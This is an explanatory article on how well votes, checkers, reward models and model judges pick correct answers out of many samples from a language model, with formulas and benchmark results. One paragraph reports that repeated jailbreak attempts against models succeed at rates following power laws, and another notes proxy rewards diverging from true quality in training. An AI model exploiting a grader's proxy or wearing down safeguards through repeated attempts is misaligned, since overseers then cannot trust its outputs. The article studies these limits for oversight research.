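# The Gap Between Generating and Recognizing Correct Answers in AI Oversight

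## What it means to produce a correct answer and to pick it out

A language model that answers the same question many times will often be right on some attempts and wrong on others. A person or program then has to choose which answer to use. The gap between generating and recognizing correct answers is the loss that occurs when the model has produced a correct answer but the person or program chooses a wrong one. Engineers care about this loss because generating many answers is a simple way to get more out of an existing model. It also matters for supervising AI systems, since supervisors spend much of their time judging work they didn't produce.

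One problem in the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, is to count the ways of rearranging the numbers 1 to 6 that bring every number back to its starting place after six repetitions. The correct answer is 396. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to a small language model sixteen times. Twelve responses ended in 1 and four ended in 396, so a system that picks the most common answer would return 1.

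The vote returned 1 even though one example is enough to rule it out. Swapping the same two numbers six times puts everything back where it began, so the arrangement that moves nothing cannot be the only one that qualifies. Confirming that the answer is 396 takes more work because it requires a proper count.

The responses differ because their tokens (words or parts of words) are usually drawn at random. A language model produces one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next one according to those probabilities. An early draw can commit a response to a good approach or to a false assumption, and the rest of the text builds on it. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, but Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that this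 leaves no variety to exploit. Even greedy decoding does not always produce the same text twice. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that numerical precision and the way a server batches its requests can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge.

### The basic terms

The per-problem success rate, p, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct. For the rearrangement problem, four of sixteen answers were correct, so its p is probably about 25%. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems in a set for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. The rearrangement problem counts as a success for pass@16, even though the vote selects a wrong answer.

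A selector is whatever chooses the one answer that the system returns, such as an editor who reads five drafts and sends one to print. The simplest automatic selector is the majority vote, also known as self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer. Hariri and colleagues prefer the term "plurality", because the winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not necessarily more than half. On another AIME problem, whose correct answer is 39, Giannone and colleagues sampled sixteen responses and got 0 six times, 501 five times and 39 twice, so the vote returned 0. In a new batch of sixteen on the same problem, two responses were again correct, but the vote returned 501.

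Best-of-n scores n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, which developers train to score answers, usually on human or automatic ratings. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons between chatbot replies can score a reply that nobody has rated. A model judge is a language model instructed to say whether an answer is correct or which of two is better. The score can also come from the sampled model itself. Giannone and colleagues ranked responses by how uncertain the model's token probabilities were towards the end of each one. On the rearrangement problem, this rule chose 396 from the same sixteen responses on which the vote failed. On the problem with answer 39, it failed too, in both batches.

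A checker is a selector that accepts or rejects each answer separately. A test suite checks a program by running it on inputs with known outputs, and Lean checks every step of a formal proof. A perfect checker, which many papers call an oracle, accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. With a perfect checker, the system solves every problem for which the model has produced at least one correct answer, so accuracy equals coverage.

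Most checkers make both kinds of mistake. Suppose one accepts three of the four responses ending in 396 and three of the twelve ending in 1. Its true positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, is 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 25%. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 50%, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones three to one.

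Recognizing a correct answer does not guarantee selecting it. A judge may rank correct answers above wrong ones most of the time and still rank a wrong one first, and best-of-n returns only the top-ranked answer. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes recognition from selection.

### One name for two quantities

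Researchers often call this gap the "generation-verification gap", but they define it in different ways. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers. Song and colleagues define it as the improvement in average quality when a model's answers are reweighted by verification scores, for example by discarding those below a threshold. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from Song's group and applies it to picking one answer out of n, where the gap is positive if the picked answer is right more often than a single generated answer would be.

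A large gap in the first sense is a problem, and Saad-Falcon's group set out to shrink it. A large gap in the second sense is useful. Shafayat's group needs that gap to be positive because otherwise their training method provides no learning signal.

Giving the two quantities separate names avoids confusion. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answer. The verification advantage is the accuracy a model gains by judging and choosing among several answers instead of giving just one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time when it gives a single answer and 55% of the time when it chooses among many, and its coverage is 90%. Its verification advantage is 15 points and its selection gap is 35 points. Choosing improved its accuracy substantially, but perfect selection would have improved it by 50 points.

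The selection gap and the selector's advantage always add up to coverage minus single-answer accuracy, which is 50 points here. For a fixed set of answers this sum is constant, so a better selector shrinks the gap and raises the advantage by the same amount. Drawing more answers can raise coverage, which may widen the selection gap even if the selector is no worse.

The published results in the table have the same structure. The AIME 2026 figures come from Giannone and colleagues, with coverage at 32 samples. The AIME 2025 figures come from *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), which used eight samples from a small model. The rest come from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. They drew 100 answers per question from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Their selector, Weaver, combines the scores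 of 33 reward models and model judges. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Test and selector | One answer | Selected answer | Coverage | Verification advantage | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, majority vote | 50.0 | 65.8 | 83.3 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| AIME 2025, majority vote | 35.7 | 45.9 | 61.4 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, self-verification | 42.9 | 43.1 | 81.0 | 0.2 | 37.9 |
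| GPQA Diamond, majority vote | 42.9 | 47.4 | 81.0 | 4.5 | 33.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, Weaver | 42.9 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 29.2 | 8.9 |

Both quantities are large on both AIME tests. On GPQA Diamond, coverage stays the same, and the choice of selector determines how the same 38 points divide. Weaver's 29 points are an advantage only in a broad sense, because other models do the judging. The self-verification row is closer to what Song's group meant, and it shows almost no advantage.

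The coverage figure for GPQA Diamond probably overstates the model's ability. Coverage depends only on final answers, and a hundred tries at a multiple-choice question will often include the right letter by luck. A selector that judges answers by their reasoning can't identify a correct answer reached through bad reasoning, so it may be unable to close some of the remaining gap. Lucky guesses are much rarer on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999.

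### Why checking might be easier than producing

The reasons to expect a verification advantage depend on the task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. The factual gap draws on the distinction in psychology between recall and recognition: a person who cannot recall a name may still recognize it in a list. Similarly, a language model can answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" with yes or no, but to answer "What is the capital of France?" it must pick the right words from its whole vocabulary. The computational gap draws on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but only moments to check. Davidson and colleagues overstate the case when they write that generating a solution is "provably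 harder" for many such problems. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ, but nobody has proved it. The aesthetic gap is the difference between being able to admire Shakespeare and being able to write like him. Aesthetic tasks have no answer key, so it is hard even to measure whether a judge is right.

Nearly all the numbers above concern mathematics and multiple-choice questions, because researchers can score those automatically. A legal memo or a research plan mixes all three kinds of task, and it is an open question how well the numbers apply to such work. The rearrangement problem is also a reason for some caution about the sudoku comparison. The popular wrong answer was easy to refute, but confirming that 396 is correct takes much the same work as solving the problem.

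### Why this is a problem of oversight

Anyone who approves a change to a program, rates a chatbot's reply or picks one of several drafts is a selector. The definitions apply to that person as they do to a voting rule, including measures of error such as the false positive rate.

The grader in a training process is also a selector. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality the developers actually want is the true reward. When the two diverge, training pushes the model towards the proxy. Shafayat and colleagues tried a very simple version, in which the grader is the model's own majority vote and each response earns a reward if it agrees with the winning answer. Applied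 to the sixteen responses on the rearrangement problem, that rule would reward the twelve that ended in 1 and not the four correct ones. Unlike a bad choice at the time of use, which affects one answer, a bad choice in training changes the model and so affects its later answers too.

Relying on human graders does not always work. Shafayat and colleagues point out that training a model to surpass people will eventually involve problems whose solutions people do not know, and people cannot give reliable feedback on those problems. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided.

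Experimenters have an answer key, so they can check whether any of the model's answers was correct. A supervisor without one who discovers that the selected answer was wrong may not know whether the model never generated a correct answer or generated one that was not selected.

### Missing, or present and not chosen

A failure means either that none of the generated answers was correct or that the selector passed over a correct one. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how often each happens. They gave 150 competition-mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and took the majority vote over sixteen responses. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the sixteen responses was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present in 43% of cases. With so few questions, that estimate is uncertain,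 and its 95% interval runs from 32% to 56%.

Other tests give quite different splits. Dividing the selection gap by the failure rate gives the share of failures in which a correct answer was available. For the majority vote on GPQA Diamond, that share is about 64%, counting correct letters chosen by luck. Ji and colleagues tested a vote over five answers on hard medical questions. The vote was right 41% of the time and coverage was 13 to 14 points higher, so a correct answer was available in a little under a quarter of the failures, and in the rest the model had not produced one.

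Whether a correct answer is missing depends on how many responses are sampled. An answer absent from sixteen responses may appear among a thousand, and the problem could then be a failure to pick it out.

The two failures need different remedies. If no response is correct, no selector can return a correct answer. A checker can at best reject every response, and a vote can't do even that because it always returns some answer. A stronger model, a hint or more attempts can help. If a correct answer is present but outnumbered, more attempts may not improve the vote's result and may make it worse. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes how extra samples raise coverage while entrenching a wrong answer that is already the most common. If the rearrangement problem's split of twelve to four reflects the model's real tendencies, 1,600 responses would contain about 400 correct ones, and the vote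 would almost certainly return the wrong answer, 1.

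## What mathematical models say about the limits of selection

Since a system can fail either by producing no correct answer or by passing one over, its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(a correct answer exists) × P(the selector returns a correct answer, given that one exists)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) builds a theory of repeated sampling on this product. The left-hand term is coverage, and we will call the right-hand term the selection rate. The product holds by definition, but it is useful because the two terms respond differently to extra samples. Extra samples can only raise coverage, but they often lower the selection rate, partly because they add wrong answers and partly because they turn up rare correct answers on hard problems, where a selector is more likely to go wrong.

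### Coverage depends on how difficulty is spread

Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. One sample fails with probability 1 - p, and all N fail with probability (1 - p)^N, so for a single problem

coverage = 1 - (1 - p)^N

If each sample has a probability p = 1% of being correct, coverage is 63% at 100 samples and more than 99% at 500. Each extra sample multiplies the chance that all samples are wrong by 1 - p, so that chance falls exponentially.

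Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate coverage from a finite batch of responses. The usual estimator, which Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, is the share of the possible smaller batches that contain a correct answer. On the rearrangement problem, four of sixteen responses were correct. Of the 4,368 ways to pick five of those sixteen, 792 contain no correct response, so the estimate of pass@5 is 82%. The method can't give pass@100 from sixteen responses, so researchers have to extrapolate.

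Success rates differ across the problems in a benchmark, so putting the average rate into the formula gives the wrong coverage. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, averages 27% on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. If p were 27% on every problem, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's measured success rate, coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

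A crude calculation explains most of this. Suppose p is zero on those 44 problems and equal across the other 84. To keep the average at 27%, p must be 41% on the 84, so ten tries will solve nearly all of them, and coverage is 65%. Raising a problem's p from 27% to 41% adds only about 4 points to its coverage at ten tries, while lowering it from 27% to zero removes all 96. *When More Sampling Hurts* proves more generally that, for a given average, any spread of difficulty lowers coverage.

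The 44 problems are mostly not hopeless, though. With 10,000 samples per problem, coverage on the same set reaches 98%.

Iyengar shows that adding a second model raises coverage only if it does better on exactly the problems that the first one fails, and models tend to fail on the same ones. Across 128 MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the problems both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models raises coverage by 1.6 points, whereas it would add about 5 points if their failures were unrelated.

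### Why the average follows a power law

As the number of samples grows, the share of problems left unsolved usually falls as a power law, which is much slower than an exponential. Each tenfold increase in samples divides the unsolved share by the same number. This seems odd, because the chance of failing any individual problem falls exponentially.

The simplest case to calculate is a benchmark whose problems have success rates, p, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share unsolved after N samples is the average of (1 - p)^N over that range, which is 1/(N + 1). So 9% of problems remain unsolved after 10 samples, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. If every problem had a success rate of 50% instead, the same average, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after 10 samples.

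This happens because the set of unsolved problems changes as sampling continues. After N samples, nearly all problems with success rates well above 1/N have been solved, and those left mostly have rates around 1/N or lower. Further progress depends on how many such problems the benchmark contains. If the share of problems with success rates below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unsolved share shrinks roughly as N^(-b). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, along with the converse under mild conditions, that if the unsolved share follows a power law, success rates near zero must be distributed this way. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is twice as many for b = 1 and about ten times as many for b = 0.3.

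Schaeffer and colleagues also studied repeated jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many variations of a harmful request until the model complies. The average success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. This exception supports the explanation, because every request had eventually worked on that model within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of very resistant requests to slow the rise in the average.

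Extending such a curve calls for caution because, as Kazdan and colleagues point out, a power law describes coverage only at large N. The unsolved share may be the sum of a large term that shrinks fast and a small one that shrinks slowly, and a short run mostly reflects the large term. They prefer to fit a distribution of difficulty to the number of successes on each problem and calculate coverage from that. Even with this method, 100 failures on a problem cannot distinguish p = 0.01% from p = 0, and more attempts can add to coverage only in the first case.

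### A vote converges on the most common answer

The result of a vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the model's most common answer wins, whether it is right or wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that the accuracy of voting across a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct, and that more samples cannot raise it beyond that limit.

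Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the correct answer to a problem, a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, and a 30% chance of giving one of many other wrong answers. A vote that picks the most common answer among sixteen samples is right about 31% of the time, roughly the same as a single sample. The scattered wrong answers rarely win the vote, but the leading wrong answer wins more often than the correct one. With 100 samples, the vote is right about 11% of the time, and with 1,000, less than once in ten thousand. Coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct, is above 99% from thirteen samples on.

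If the correct answer stays at 30% but the errors are spread evenly over eight wrong answers, at 8.75% each, a vote over 100 samples is right more than 99% of the time. The per-problem success rate and the coverage at every N are the same in both cases.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on how fast this happens. If the leading answer has probability u and another has probability v, the chance that the vote returns the other one is at most

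(1 - (√u - √v)²)^N

If the leading answer has a 40% chance of appearing in each sample and the runner-up has 30%, each additional sample multiplies the bound by 0.993. If the chances are 30% and 8.75%, the factor is 0.937. Close contests therefore take hundreds of samples to settle. The formula is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong, so a vote can settle on a wrong answer as quickly as on a right one. An engineer who tests voting with sixteen samples may see no harm on a problem where a larger vote would nearly always pick the wrong answer.

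Scattered errors are common enough to matter. *When More Sampling Hurts* analyzes 256 answers from a very small Llama model to each of 500 MATH problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. So more than half of the problems the vote got right were ones the model usually got wrong.

Wrong answers also often get the most votes. Li and Long took nine responses to each of the same 500 problems from two other models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and the open Qwen2.5-7B. With gpt-4.1-mini, a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems, and with Qwen2.5-7B this happened on 27.2%. On most of these problems, none of the nine responses was correct. On 6.6% of all problems for each model, at least one response was correct but a wrong answer won the vote. Li and Long capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so some correct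 answers may be missing because the responses were cut off.

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared one sample with a vote over 64 on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. For one small model, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. For another, it lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions but raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3%. This is possible because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and its most common answer is wrong, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If it answers correctly 40% of the time and its most common answer is correct, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. Voting also works poorly on multiple-choice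 questions, because wrong answers are spread over few options. With four options, a correct answer with less than 25% of the probability can never be the most likely one.

The assumption that errors scatter across different answers may be becoming less accurate as models improve. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the model reasoned. A reasoning model gives fewer wrong answers, but agreement among its samples is weaker evidence that they are right.

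### A fallible checker has a precision limit

A checker can accept or reject an answer regardless of how common it is, so it can select a correct answer that would lose a vote. It is limited instead by its own errors. Suppose the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the checker accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

Write TPR for the checker's true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The chance that a sample is both correct and accepted is

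a = TPR × p

and the chance that the checker accepts a sample at all, correct or not, is

s = a + FPR × (1 - p)

The checker accepts at least one of N samples with probability 1 - (1 - s)^N. Whenever it does, the returned answer is correct with probability a/s, which is the checker's precision on this problem. Multiplying the two gives the chance of success:

S = (a/s)(1 - (1 - s)^N)

Extra samples push the bracket towards 1 and leave a/s alone. Accuracy therefore rises towards the precision and stops there.

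If a hard problem has p = 5% and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then a = 0.045 and s = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14. The precision is 32%, which is much lower than the checker's error rates might suggest. Out of 1,000 samples, the checker accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones but also 95 of the 950 wrong ones. The table shows how the results change as the number of samples grows, for this checker and for two that accept fewer wrong answers. All figures are percentages.

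| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy with FPR 10% | Accuracy with FPR 1% | Accuracy with FPR 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 37 |
| 100 | 99 | 32 | 82 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 83 | 100 |

Between 10 and 100 samples, coverage rises by 59 points, but accuracy with the checker that has a 10% false positive rate rises by only 7. Lowering that rate to 1% raises the limit on accuracy to about 83%. Raising the same checker's true positive rate from 90% to 100% would raise its limit by only 2 points, to 34%. The last column is for a checker that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects a tenth of the correct ones. Those rejections only delay success, since later samples will include another correct answer.

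At ten samples, the 1% checker is nearly as good as one that accepts no wrong answers. Iyengar proves that using a fallible checker instead lowers accuracy by at most N × FPR, so the loss is small when N is much smaller than 1/FPR. A successful trial with few samples is therefore weak evidence about how the checker will perform with many.

Converting the limit into odds makes it easier to see what a checker needs. For an accepted answer,

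odds of being correct = p/(1 - p) × TPR/FPR

To be 90% sure that an accepted answer is correct, we need odds of 9 to 1. If 5% of sampled answers are correct (p = 5%) and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones, it can accept at most about 0.5% of the wrong ones. If p = 0.1%, it can accept only about 0.01% of them. Massive sampling looks most attractive when correct answers are rare, but those problems also require the most accurate checkers.

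Selection does even worse on problems that the model cannot solve at all, because any answer the checker accepts is wrong. With 100 samples, a checker with a 10% false positive rate will almost certainly accept at least one, and a checker with a 1% rate will do so 63% of the time. A checker's advantage over a vote is that it can reject every answer, and heavy sampling gradually removes that advantage.

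Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, against the hope that a weak model with enough attempts could match a strong one. They compare the strong model's accuracy on a single try with the weak model's accuracy on answers that pass the checker. If the strong model's accuracy is higher, the weak model can't catch up, however many samples it takes. A model with 40% accuracy on its first try would therefore beat the one in the example above, which is limited to 32%. In their programming experiments, several weaker models fell short of GPT-4o in this way.

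Stroebl and colleagues also penalize wrong answers. In the 10% example, accepted answers are wrong about twice as often as they are right, so returning nothing is better if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. For a set of problems of mixed difficulty, the best number of samples may be small, because the first accepted answers come mostly from easy problems and are mostly correct, while later ones come from hard problems and are more often wrong. They found that the best number was often below ten even when they ignored the compute used for sampling.

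Many checkers produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be for acceptance. Raising this threshold makes the checker accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a system that keeps sampling until an answer clears the threshold. The system's accuracy is again the precision a/s, and it needs 1/s samples on average. In the example, that is about 7 samples at a false positive rate of 10% and 18 at 1%. As the threshold rises further, accuracy depends on the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those with the highest scores. If that ratio levels off, so does accuracy.

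This makes performance hard to forecast. When the threshold is lenient, performance depends on how well the checker weeds out the answers it scores lowest, but when the threshold is strict, it depends on the answers the checker scores highest, so good performance under one guarantees very little about the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that any results observed up to a given budget fit both a scoring rule that eventually reaches 100% accuracy and one that falls to zero. Even if one rules out odd scoring rules whose accuracy can fall, the same early results are compatible with no further gain. Performance also depends on extreme scores when a system returns the highest-scoring answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes this case as a contest between the top scores of correct and wrong answers.

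### More judges can lower precision

Taking the majority vote of several unreliable judges works very well when their errors are independent. If three judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a majority accepts 97.2% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones. On the problem with p = 5%, this raises precision from 32% to 65%.

However, judges often share errors, and a wrong answer with a plausible mistake may fool most of them. Iyengar therefore gives each answer its own probability of being accepted by a randomly chosen judge. Majority voting pushes the probability of acceptance towards 0 if it is below one half and towards 1 if it is above. The majority almost always rejects a wrong answer that fools 5% of judges. If a wrong answer fools 75% of judges, the majority is more likely to accept it than a single judge would be.

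Let T1 and F1 be the true and false positive rates of one judge, and Tk and Fk those of a majority of k judges. Replacing one judge with k lowers the precision exactly when

Fk/F1 > Tk/T1

In words, precision falls if voting multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of correct ones.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of answers are correct (p = 40%). Of the wrong answers, 60% fool each judge with probability 75%, and the other 40% do so with probability 5%. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. As the panel grows, that figure rises toward 60%, because the majority ends up accepting every wrong answer in the first group. Suppose also that all judges accept the same 90% of correct answers and reject the rest. Voting then doesn't change the share of correct answers accepted, and precision falls from 56% toward 50%.

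The panel can accept more wrong answers than a single judge without being harmful. If the wrong answers stay the same but each judge accepts any correct answer with probability 60%, a large panel accepts all correct answers instead of the 60% that a single judge accepts. Precision then rises from 46% to 53%, even though more wrong answers get through.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar compared one model judge with the majority vote of nine calls to judges drawn from a pool of eight. On MATH-500, the panel met the condition for lower precision, but accuracy changed by only -0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, the panel rejected more wrong answers and accuracy rose by as much as 4.8 points. The shared-error argument therefore doesn't justify assuming that panels do harm, but it is a good reason to measure a panel before paying for it.

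### How to tell which factor is the limit

A developer can find the weaker term by testing on problems with known answers. They draw as many samples per problem as the real system will use, run the selector, and record coverage C and final accuracy A. The selection rate is A/C. If C is larger than A/C, selection is the bigger limit. If C is smaller, the model isn't producing enough correct answers.

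The rule comes from comparing two ideal improvements. A perfect selector would raise accuracy from A to C, while perfect coverage with the same selection rate would raise it to A/C. The second estimate is generous, because problems the model has not yet solved are probably harder for the selector too.

With the 10% checker, the most useful improvement can change with the number of samples. At ten samples, coverage is 40% and the selection rate is 62%. A perfect selector would add 15 points and perfect coverage would add 37, so more samples or a better model would help most. At 100 samples, coverage is 99% and the selection rate is 32%, so more samples would barely help. Iyengar reports that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, voting stalls near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. In that case, a perfect selector would add 55 points and perfect coverage would add about one.

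The developer can also check the selector by doubling the number of samples. If coverage rises and accuracy doesn't, the selector is failing to use the new correct answers. Because of the forecasting result from Dorner and colleagues, the developer should run these tests at the budget the system will use. Looking at individual problems also helps because, as Bahuguna found, an average that barely moves may combine large gains on some problems with losses on many others.

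The choice of problems can change whether generation or selection appears to be the main bottleneck. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) tests models that turn compiled programs back into source code, comparing a random pick with a perfect pick from the same pool of candidates. It reports differences of 16.3 to 33.4 points across four configurations and presents them as evidence of a hidden selection bottleneck. But the comparison leaves out every input for which the model produced no program that would compile. In the configuration with the 16.3-point gap, that removes 572 of 1,000 inputs. Counting them as failures lowers coverage from 75.7% to about 32% and the gap to about 7 points, so in that configuration producing a working program is much harder than selecting one.

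### What the formulas assume

The coverage formula assumes that samples for a given problem are independent. This seems safe for fresh draws from an unchanged model. *When More Sampling Hurts* compared five separate runs on the same problems and found that each problem's success rate varied little between runs beyond sampling noise. The assumption fails when later attempts use earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude systems that reflect on their mistakes, repair code after seeing test results or adapt a jailbreak to the last refusal. Such systems, which include many AI agents, may do much better than the formula predicts, or may repeat an early mistake.

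The checker formulas also assume fixed error rates. A checker may accept answers more readily on easy problems than on hard ones, or the reverse. Its error rates may also change when it sees different kinds of wrong answer, either from a new model or from the same model after training against the checker.

Variation between problems can be enough to make a prediction inaccurate. When Iyengar used the judges' average error rates on GPQA, the formula predicted that nine judge calls would add 10.0 points at 64 samples, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using the judges' behavior on individual problems from a separate calibration set lowered the prediction to 4.6.

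## Experiments that sample many answers and take a vote

The formulas depend on facts that only experiments can supply, most importantly how often a model's wrong answers match. The first results were encouraging. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing greedy decoding, then the usual way to answer reasoning problems, with majority voting. They gave the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering, sampled 40 responses to each question, and used a simple rule to extract the final answer from each response for the count.

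In one question, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

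On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like this one, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. It raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%, but that of UL2, a much smaller model, only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The baseline in these comparisons is greedy decoding, which can do better than a single random response, so the verification advantage may be larger than these gains. On one algebra test, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one random response and 26.9% with a vote among 40 responses.

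Wang and colleagues argued that voting helps because correct lines of reasoning, however different, lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. On GSM8K, the larger the share of responses that agreed with the winning answer, the more often that answer was correct. They suggested treating low agreement as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the response, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as a plain count, because the model assigned its responses nearly equal probabilities. Most of the benefit of voting came from the first five or ten responses.

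### Ten thousand samples

Two years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried far larger numbers of samples on five sets of tasks.

| Task | Problems | What counts as correct | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 grade-school word problems | The final answer matches the key | 10,000 |
| MATH | 128 harder word problems | The final answer matches the key | 10,000 |
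| MiniF2F-MATH | 130 mathematical statements written in Lean | Lean accepts the proof | 10,000 |
| CodeContests | Programming-competition problems | The program passes hidden test cases | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 reported issues in real software | The edited code passes unit tests | 250 |

They used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for the first four, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for the last. Each attempt at a SWE-bench problem is a whole session of searching a code repository and editing a file, so they stopped at 250 attempts to save money.

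They estimated coverage at k samples with the batch-counting method from the previous section. For a problem with C correct responses out of N, it gives

pass@k = 1 - (N - C choose k) / (N choose k)

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k responses out of N. The estimator is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the experiment it would average out to the true coverage. Putting the observed success rate C/N into the formula 1 - (1 - p)^k gives figures that are too low on average, because it allows the same wrong response to come up twice in one batch. On the rearrangement problem, the cruder method estimates pass@5 at 76% instead of 82%.

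On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, which is all but two of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues tried three selectors that had no access to the answer key: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selector that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. The 9,900 extra samples produced correct answers to about twenty more problems, but this selector chose a correct answer for only about one more. All three selectors levelled off at around 100 samples, as expected for the majority vote.

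The results are very different when a program can check each response. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Five attempts from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt from GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

The 56% figure applies only when the developer already has the right tests, because the same tests pick the solution and grade it. A programmer facing a new bug often has no test that detects it. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench issues, the test suite also gave inconsistent results on the same code, although leaving those issues out made little difference. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and the tests rejected some of these solutions for 35 of 122 problems.

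### How many correct answers are lucky

Guessing can also inflate coverage on GSM8K and MATH, where many answers are short numbers. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, where a correct response is a whole working program, no Pythia model solved any problems with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Lucky guesses on MATH may also explain part of the difference.

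The researchers did check whether a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was reaching correct answers by luck. They read 105 of its correct responses to GSM8K and found sound reasoning in 96. Six had flawed reasoning, and the other three matched an answer key that was itself wrong. Even on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of the 12 responses with a valid key. This is good evidence that Llama wasn't guessing on GSM8K, but weaker evidence about MATH, where the coverage gained after the first 100 samples came from much rarer answers.

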